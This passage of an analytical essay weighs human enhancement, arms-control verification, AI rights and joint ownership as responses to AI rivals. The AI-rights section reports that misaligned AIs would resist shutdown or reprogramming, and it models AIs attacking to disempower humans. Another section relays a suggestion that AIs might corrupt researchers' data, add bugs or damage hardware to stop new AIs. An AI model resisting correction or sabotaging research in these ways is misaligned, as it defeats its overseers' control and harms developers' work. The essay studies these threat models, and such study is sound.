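All of the human results concern lost abilities. A person who moves a cursor slightly faster than a mouse user has gained a good replacement for a hand, but none of these measures shows an improvement in memory, learning or reasoning. Arbaugh, whose story Vance tells in *The Merge*, can move a chess piece by thinking about it, but he still has to choose the move.

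Faster communication would help only as much as slow communication holds people back. According to Ma (2024) in *Fortune*, Musk's long-term goal is to bring humans and AI closer together by letting people communicate much more. Suppose someone spends half of the working day getting information into and out of a computer and the other half thinking. Even an instantaneous interface would at most double that person's output. In the earlier example, that doubling would gain 4.8 months.

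### Why genetic enhancement takes decades

Genetic methods might improve reasoning itself, but they work slowly. In embryo selection, the least drastic method, parents using in vitro fertilization choose the embryo whose genes predict the highest intelligence. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 would be 25, and ready to begin a research career, in about 2052. An AI whose capabilities doubled every 4 months would double 75 times in those 25 years, so the exact size of the child's advantage would hardly matter in a race.

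For the same reason, Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, expects genetic engineering to matter only if advanced AI is still decades away. He also doubts that treating adults would be a shortcut. Many of the genes behind differences in intelligence act while the brain is first developing, so changing them in an adult may come too late.

### Cyborg horses and hybrid minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that trying to keep pace is hopeless. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI*, another of the book's online supplements, they compare enhanced humans with cyborg horses. A horse with mechanical parts that could keep up with a racing car might be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908, when the Model T went on sale, even by starting twenty years earlier. Improving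 an animal while keeping it alive is much harder than building a machine from scratch.

They also argue that implants would have to compete with tools that already work well. People take in text efficiently by reading a screen, and a keyboard is a good way to produce it. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to what a person already believes and can do. Scientists would first have to learn how the brain stores thoughts and experiences, which they are far from doing.

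If researchers working on human enhancement did make progress, AI researchers might use the discovery first. Bain, McCay and Singh (2026) argue in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill* that implants will produce data that help scientists model the brain, and that AI developers could use those models. An enhancement can therefore leave an agent worse off against its rival. Suppose the research that makes agent A ten times as capable also shortens the time its rival B takes to double in capability from 4 months to 3.5. After a little less than eight years, A would be further behind B than if it had never enhanced itself.

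A person who merged with an AI would benefit from the AI's improvement, but Shulman says the combination would soon be basically an AI system. If a person and a machine contribute equally at first, and the machine's contribution doubles every 4 months while the person's stays the same, the person supplies 11 percent of the total after one year, 1.5 percent after two and 0.2 percent after three. Shulman expects enhancement to let humans keep up for a few weeks or months at most once AI research is rapidly improving AI.

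A hybrid of human and machine might still need the person for something the machine can't do, but then the person could hold it back. If a tenth of the work has to pass through a human brain at human speed, the hybrid can never work more than ten times as fast as a human alone. An AI that started at human speed and doubled every 4 months would pass that limit in about 13 months. An owner who wanted the most capable system would then have a reason to remove the person.

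In chess, the strongest player is now a computer alone, not a human–computer team. A reader commenting on *We have to Upgrade*, the essay Shulman was answering, pointed to a theory that each field passes through three periods, in which the strongest are first humans, then humans working with AI, and finally AI alone. If that is right, merging with AI makes people more capable for a time, and the length of that time varies by field.

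Shulman also objects to merging with AI for safety. It would be reckless to let an AI that people don't trust read and write to their brains, and one that they trust and that wants to help can understand them well enough through ordinary speech. Merging is therefore most dangerous when people have failed to align the AI, which is the situation it is meant to address.

### What defenders reply

*We have to Upgrade* (2023) accepts that humans will probably fail to keep pace with advanced AI but argues that they should try anyway, because no unenhanced human could control a much more intelligent AI for long, and those who did would probably misuse it. The essay estimates that enhancement is 15 years away but that humans will keep control for only about 6. To close this gap, it suggests speeding up brain research with more money and AI assistance, and slowing AI development.

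Several readers thought that 15 years was far too optimistic. One gave the estimate essentially no chance, because nobody knows how to raise average human intelligence significantly. This reader said that even if researchers already had a method that worked in chimpanzees, adapting and testing it for people would probably take 15 years. Another, who had studied neuroscience hoping to enhance human intelligence, came to think that such enhancement was 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic medicine supports treating disease much more readily than improving on normal health.

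Other defenders rely on markets. McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, presents human superintelligence as a second route alongside AI superintelligence and wants to accelerate the technology behind it. A reader of *We have to Upgrade* similarly argued that investors will help pay for implants because implants can earn money before they serve their larger purpose.

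One advocate of enhancement complained in 2026 that brain-interface companies were working almost entirely on prosthetics, which need at most a few thousand connections to the brain, rather than on raising intelligence. The advocate estimated that raising intelligence would take a few hundred million connections, or about 16 doublings from 4,000. The hardware might require cables and cooling pipes that pass through the skull. One company, Merge Labs, aims for that many connections without such surgery, but the advocate thinks it needs at least another decade, even with a lot of help from AI.

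Uploading could do more, because it would change how fast humans improve. Shulman expects emulations, the copies that uploading would create, to be far more powerful than implants. People could run them faster and make more copies as hardware improved. If half of an AI's doublings came from hardware and half from better algorithms, an emulation that benefited only from hardware would double every 8 months. A tenfold enhancement would then give humans 27 months instead of 16.

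Emulations would still fall behind, and it is unclear whether they would be the people they copy. Scientists who understood parts of the brain well enough to emulate them might also be able to build a new kind of AI before they could copy any particular person. Shulman therefore thinks emulation would be a good project for early advanced AI, if people could trust that AI with the work.

A defender of enhancement could accept all this and still value a brief advantage. If the most important decisions about AI occur within a few years, people who are more capable during those years might make better decisions. Shulman agrees that this is where enhancement could help, for example by making developers more likely to align an early system. He also suggests that implants might let the leaders of the United States and China check whether the other was telling the truth about an AI treaty, which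 would help with a commitment problem without making either leader more intelligent.

### Smarter humans who could solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose trying to match AI but want to make some people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help*, they argue that alignment is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a working solution from one that only seems convincing. They compare these researchers to alchemists who believed they were learning to make gold. They think handing the problem to an AI wouldn't help, because an AI intelligent enough to solve it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer.

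They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so they would probably share most human goals. This seems reasonable for modest enhancements, which change less about a person than merging or uploading would. It is less clear that more intelligence would cure overconfidence, since very intelligent people can be good at defending their mistakes.

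The 2026 advocate of high-resolution implants has a similar aim. A person far more capable than anyone alive might find a precise mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction, or be persuasive enough to negotiate a pause in AI development. This is a much lower target than parity with AI, because an enhanced mathematician can contribute a proof without thinking as fast as an AI.

However, the proof must be finished before the AI is built. Yudkowsky and Soares want many enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the problem. They don't believe this could happen while AI development continues, so they want to shut down the leading AI companies first. If the researchers came from embryos selected today, the halt would have to last about 25 years before they could start work.

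Under the growth formula, slowing or halting AI makes a large difference. If AI's doubling time rose from 4 months to 12 in the earlier example, AI would be about 6 times as capable as humans after five years instead of 5,800 times. A tenfold enhancement would give humans 80 more months instead of 16. If AI stopped improving entirely, any steady human improvement would be enough, however slow. The former neuroscience student also favored delay, judging that extra effort does more to lengthen the time before humans lose control than to shorten the research on enhancement. The student thought about 20 years of delay would be needed and began working toward it.

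Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very uncertain that the plan would work even with a halt, and they recommend it as one of several to pursue. They also take seriously the worry that the enhanced researchers might seize power. Everyone else would be watching a rival grow stronger. In response, they propose choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work in an institution with good incentives.

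## Restraint, trade and other alternatives to enhancement

The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would require competing AI companies to hold back together. Any two rivals could try a similar agreement, in which each gives up enhancement if the other does too. Whether the agreement lasts depends on what each rival would do if it expected the other to comply.

### When both sides would rather refrain

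Suppose A and B are equally strong and contest a prize worth 1. If both enhance themselves, or neither does, they split the prize evenly. If only one does, it takes the whole prize by force, which destroys a tenth of it. Enhancing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B enhances | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A enhances** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

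Two rivals deciding whether to enhance themselves face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by enhancing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to enhance, although both would prefer that neither did.

Suppose an enhancement has a 60 percent chance of preserving the enhancer's goals, and the enhancer gets nothing if those goals change.

| | B enhances | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
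| **A enhances** | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.44, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0.44 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each side now prefers to refrain if the other does, but still prefers to enhance if the other enhances. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, in which either everyone builds advanced AI to defend against everyone else's, or nobody builds it because it is dangerous.

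In this example, the game is a stag hunt if the chance of keeping one's goals is between 20 and 67 percent. Above that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and below it neither side enhances. If taking the prize by force destroyed half of it, the game would be a stag hunt even with no risk to anyone's goals, because winning alone would be worth less than an even split. If a side that fell behind still got 0.15, a 40 percent chance of keeping its goals would no longer justify enhancing, even against a rival that did.

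A stag hunt still requires trust. If A has a 60 percent chance of keeping its goals when it enhances itself, it should refrain only if it is at least 77 percent sure that B will too. If the chance is 40 percent, A needs to be only 29 percent sure. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when enhancement is more dangerous to the enhancer, but both sides have to recognize the danger. If B wrongly believes that its goals are certain to survive, it will enhance itself regardless of what A does, and A then does best to enhance itself too, even though it understands the risk.

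Repetition can sustain restraint in the prisoner's dilemma as well. Suppose a new prize arrives every year and an enhancement gives an advantage only for that year. A side that breaks the agreement gains 0.3 at once but loses 0.1 in every later year if its rival responds by enhancing from then on. Restraint holds if each side values next year's payoffs at least 75 percent as much as this year's. It fails if one year's lead is enough to eliminate the rival, because nobody is then left to respond.

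Restraint is less attractive to a side that starts out weak, because it preserves the gap. If A is the weaker side, restraint is still better for A than enhancement if B would match whatever A did, or if A would fall further behind without an agreement. But if A could catch up by enhancing itself, restraint would mean giving up that chance.

### Why restraint is hard to verify

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states so rarely agree to limit their arms, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect its arms. They ask why states usually refuse to allow this.

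They answer that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to reassure the inspecting side, but not so revealing that it would do better to break the deal and attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

For example, in a variant of the base model, A's chance of winning is 0.2, and B would lose 0.05 by fighting. A can secretly spend 0.05 to raise its chance to 0.5, which would give it 0.425 of the prize in later bargaining. If B catches A, A gets nothing.

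| Inspections | A's chance of winning if B uses what it learns | Least A must get to comply | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Catch 60% of cheating and reveal little else | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Catch 60% of cheating and reveal A's weak points | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Only the second arrangement leaves room for a deal, because A would cheat without inspections, and B would rather attack after very revealing ones than give A enough to keep it from cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's own model, a larger surplus from avoiding an arms race can make up for weaker monitoring, because the inspecting side can offer more for compliance and withdraw it if it finds a violation.

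Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered arms that each side could monitor without the other's help.

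This is discouraging for agreements to limit AI or other general abilities. Satellites can't detect a better algorithm, and an inspector who examined a rival's most capable system might learn how to copy or disable it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want to limit a technology's valuable civilian uses along with its military ones. An agreement on something large and visible, such as the number of data centers, would be easier to check, but it wouldn't stop improvements in software.

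Uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make adversaries more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of a 2026 book. An agent that can't get an inspection agreement now may therefore get one later, even if the technology has not changed.

### Whether AI systems could refrain together

AI systems that feared their own successors would also have to worry that other AIs would improve themselves anyway. Salib thinks AIs might solve this problem more easily than humans could. They could show one another their code, an AI could predict the choices of an exact copy of itself, and very few AIs might be capable of self-improvement at first.

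AIs can in principle solve the prisoner's dilemma by showing each other their code. Suppose each AI runs a program that refrains if the other's program is identical and enhances otherwise. Neither gains by changing its program in order to enhance, because the other would then enhance too, and the one that changed would get 0.4 instead of 0.5.

But this requires each AI to understand what the other's code will do. An AI that can't find its own goals in its parameters, and so has reason to refrain from enhancing itself, would also struggle to find a rival's intentions in the rival's parameters. If it could read parameters reliably, it would be much closer to aligning its own successor and would have less reason to refrain. Salib acknowledges that making the code comprehensible may be hard. Each AI would also have to check that its rival was running the code it had shown, and that the rival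 had no second copy improving itself elsewhere.

Exact copies avoid some of this because they will probably make the same choice in the same situation. They may choose differently once their situations differ. For example, if each copy's goal refers to itself, a copy that controls a data center has an opportunity that the others lack.

Universal restraint becomes less likely as the number of AIs grows. If each AI independently has a 95 percent chance of refraining from self-enhancement, the chance that all of them refrain is 77 percent for five AIs but only 8 percent for fifty. Salib expects that humans would keep building new AIs, which might not join the agreement. He suggests that existing AIs could respond by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. This would give humans a strong reason to shut them down, so restraint among the AIs could lead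 to conflict with people.

Mutual restraint is therefore most plausible among a few copies of one system that can inspect the same hardware. AIs from competing developers would need the kind of verification that states have found so difficult.

### Weakness as a commitment

An agent can also commit to restraint on its own, in a way it can't reverse. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by giving up some of its options. He imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim can solve the problem by committing a crime in front of the kidnapper or confessing to an old one. The kidnapper could then blackmail him, so he can safely let the victim go.

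The same logic applies to an agent whose rival fears its growth. In the earlier example of secret enhancement, A got 0.23 on average but would have got 0.325 if it could have proved that it was staying weak. A should be willing to give up as much as 0.095 of its payoff for a believable way to make its own enhancement impossible. It might dismantle its only suitable factory, or give control of its code to a third party that B trusts.

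Giving up present strength, unlike giving up the ability to grow, immediately weakens A's bargaining position. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.2 to 0.1, an even split of the surplus would give it 0.1 less in every negotiation. Deliberate weakness works better than enhancement when the main danger is a preventive attack and B can see that the sacrifice is permanent. It doesn't protect A from a rival that would attack anyway because A is easy to rob.

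Weakness can also help an agent hold out for more. A negotiator who has no authority to accept less than half can't give in to pressure, and a rival that knows this may offer half. In a 2026 model of how AI systems prepare to bargain with each other, each system eventually commits to a program that determines its demands and what it will do if talks fail. Until each knows the other's program, it can bind itself to partial constraints, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend more time preparing.

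In this model, an agent may prefer not to know what its rival has done. If B expects A to learn of B's commitment and give way, B has a reason to commit early to a large share. By closing the channel through which it would learn of the commitment, A shows B that committing early won't influence it. But B can close its channel too, and the two may then commit to incompatible demands, as in Nash's demand game.

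The agents could reduce this danger by adding a clause that lets them renegotiate in that case. This may be harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Developing the tools for such commitments also takes time and resources, so the tools are partly an enhancement themselves. But B can gain from them too, because a more reliable promise from A allows deals that B would otherwise have to refuse.

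### Trade backed by legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to change the conflict between humans and AI by giving both sides more to lose from it. They consider AI systems that are about as capable as people and have at least partly misaligned goals. Under current law these systems are property. A company that owns one has good reason to replace it with a better-aligned one, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 80 percent is worth much more to it than one with an overlap of 40 percent. The AI has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals after being switched off or reprogrammed.

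In one model of conflict between humans and an AI, each side chooses between attacking, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, and leaving the other alone. The model's illustrative payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler legal remedies. Threatening to punish AIs for bad behavior would add little, because they already expect to be shut down. AIs would find it hard to trust a right not to be shut down, since humans might withdraw it as AI became more capable. Such a right would also mostly move value from one side to the other, so whether it brought peace would depend heavily on the exact payoffs.

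They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A single contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce small exchanges. Humans might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides slightly better off, and an attack would prevent any future ones.

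To see how much trade this requires, suppose each side gains 200 a year from it and values each year's gain at 95 percent of the previous year's. The whole stream is worth 4,000, so the payoffs become:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | 7,000, 7,000 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but each side now prefers peace if it thinks the chance that the other will be peaceful is more than one in three. If the stream of trade were worth only 2,500, that chance would have to be more than two in three. If it were worth less than 2,000, or 100 a year, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

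Whether trade stays above that level depends on what humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, people could still have something to sell even if AI became better at every task. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each inspection it does, so it would gain by paying a person less than that to do the inspection instead.

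This holds only while the AI's time is scarce. If the energy and land that support one person could run another AI, the first AI would do better to take them and get 10 inspections an hour instead of one. Mohseni points out that what humans add may also be worth less than the share of resources they need.

He replies to Salib and Goldstein that the gains from trade fall to zero as the AI stops depending on people, so legal rights can't keep the peace by themselves. A law might still bind the AI after that, but someone would have to enforce it. If the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on that AI caring about them. Salib and Goldstein partly accept this limit. They set aside the most capable systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking.

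The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long trade will stay useful. Property rights might even shorten that time. An AI that can keep its earnings can buy robots and power plants, and so become more independent. Humans who foresee this have a reason to act before trade loses its value, which brings back the problem of preventive attack.

Trade is a better strategy than enhancement for the weaker side as long as that side supplies something its rival can't cheaply replace. Trade doesn't require a race, and unlike arming, it makes both sides richer. But a weaker side that relies on trade should use that time to prepare for when its rival no longer depends on it.

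### Measuring, capping and sharing power

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause he identifies of war between humans and AI. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he wants better tests of military ability, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. Better measurement helps a weaker agent if its rival underestimates it. But it can hurt an agent that benefits from a bluff, or reveal a coming power shift early enough for a rival to attack before it happens.

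Measurement may also become harder when it matters most. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge are rapidly making work cheaper to automate, while people have limited time to check that work. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors.

To prevent sudden power shifts, Goldstein would limit how quickly AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. A cap can work even if the two sides become unequal. In the earlier ten-prize example, the declining side tolerated a large total shift as long as it came in small steps. While a side that is falling behind can still enforce a cap, the cap is a better option for it than enhancement, because slowing the rival may take fewer resources than catching up.

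Goldstein's third group of remedies would make it easier to limit a war. Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides had borders to respect. They could also adopt a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard and publish a list that matched each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. Both measures might keep a war from becoming total, but they would give the two sides less reason to avoid one.

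He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing states or in a democratic state of their own. Democracies almost never fight one another, and a party with a vote can pursue some of its aims without force. However, this evidence comes from human states, and AIs, unlike humans, can copy themselves. A thousand AI citizens that copied themselves once a month would outnumber a million people within ten months. Giving each copy a vote would mean humans peacefully giving up control, but the AIs might consider the arrangement unfair if their copies couldn't vote.

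Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein also wants to make it harder for AIs to act together, for example by building them with different designs and tying each to a particular country. Giving them a shared territory and government would make it easier. Political participation is more attractive than enhancement when a side expects to become weaker but can still write rules that protect minorities. Those rules then have to survive after the majority no longer needs that side's consent.

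### Owning a powerful system jointly

Rivals that would otherwise race to build a powerful system could build one together and agree on whom it will serve. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight wastes an opportunity if the owners have different beliefs about the world.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its color. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer this policy.

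Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy works like a series of such bets. Suppose the owners' interests begin with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and they had given probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$ to what the system then observes. The weight on A's interests becomes

$$\frac{w_A P_A}{w_A P_A + w_B P_B}$$

If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9. The robot then prefers giving her the whole cake, which scores 27, to splitting it, which scores 20.

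A jointly owned system could help rivals who disagree about who would win a race. Suppose each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and that racing would destroy a tenth of the prize. Each expects 0.63 from the race, so no fixed division of the prize can satisfy both. If they can find a harmless test on which they disagree just as strongly, the system can give the whole prize to whichever side predicted the result. Each then expects 0.7 without racing.

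The arrangement is dangerous for an owner that predicts badly. If B gives each of ten events a probability of 80 percent, A gives each only 60 percent, and all ten occur, A's weight falls from half to about 5 percent. A more capable B could therefore end up with almost everything without a fight. A could insist on a minimum share, but both would then expect less at the start.

Joint ownership is better than enhancement when A has little chance of winning the race alone and B needs something that A can contribute. It also requires a system that will follow the agreed policy even after one owner has lost its bet and wants to back out. States or companies might be able to build such a system if they can solve alignment. Humans who can't align an AI rival gain little from joint ownership, because they can't rely on the shared system either.

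### Leaving a rival less to win

A weak agent can also make itself less worth defeating. In the original bargaining example, A has a 0.2 chance of winning, a fight would reduce A's payoff by 0.2 and B's by 0.05, and A gets 0.125 from an even split of the surplus. Suppose A makes half of the prize worthless to B after a conquest, for example by relying on skilled people who would leave or on machines that would stop working without A's approval. A fight is then worth 0.35 to B instead of 0.75, and A's share rises to 0.325.

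This is less than the 0.425 that A got by building an army able to win half the time, but more than the 0.275 it got from missiles. It also gives B less reason for alarm, because A is no better at attacking and the least it would accept is still 0.

It would even make a later enhancement safer. In the two-period example, B attacked to stop A's chance of winning from rising to 0.6, because an attack was worth 1.55 to B. If B would lose half of both prizes by conquering A, an attack is worth only 0.75, and B does better to wait.

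Removing what an attacker wants has another advantage when the attacker keeps improving. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model attackers and defenders that both use increasingly capable AI. A defender that relies on detection has to keep up with the attacker's capability. But if the defender completely removes a function that could be used to cause a catastrophe, no attacker can exploit that function, however capable. For example, a bank that no longer lets software make irreversible transfers doesn't have to detect every new way of tricking the software into making one, though it loses whatever it gained from fast transfers. The numbers in the model are illustrative, so it can't show how often removing a function is worth the loss.

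The approach works best if B attacks for gain and wants something A can withhold or do without. It works poorly if B wants land or energy, which stay useful to whoever takes them, or wants to remove A as a future threat. A plan to destroy the prize after losing is as hard to believe as other threats that would harm A if carried out, so the arrangement has to take effect automatically, and B has to know about it before deciding whether to attack.
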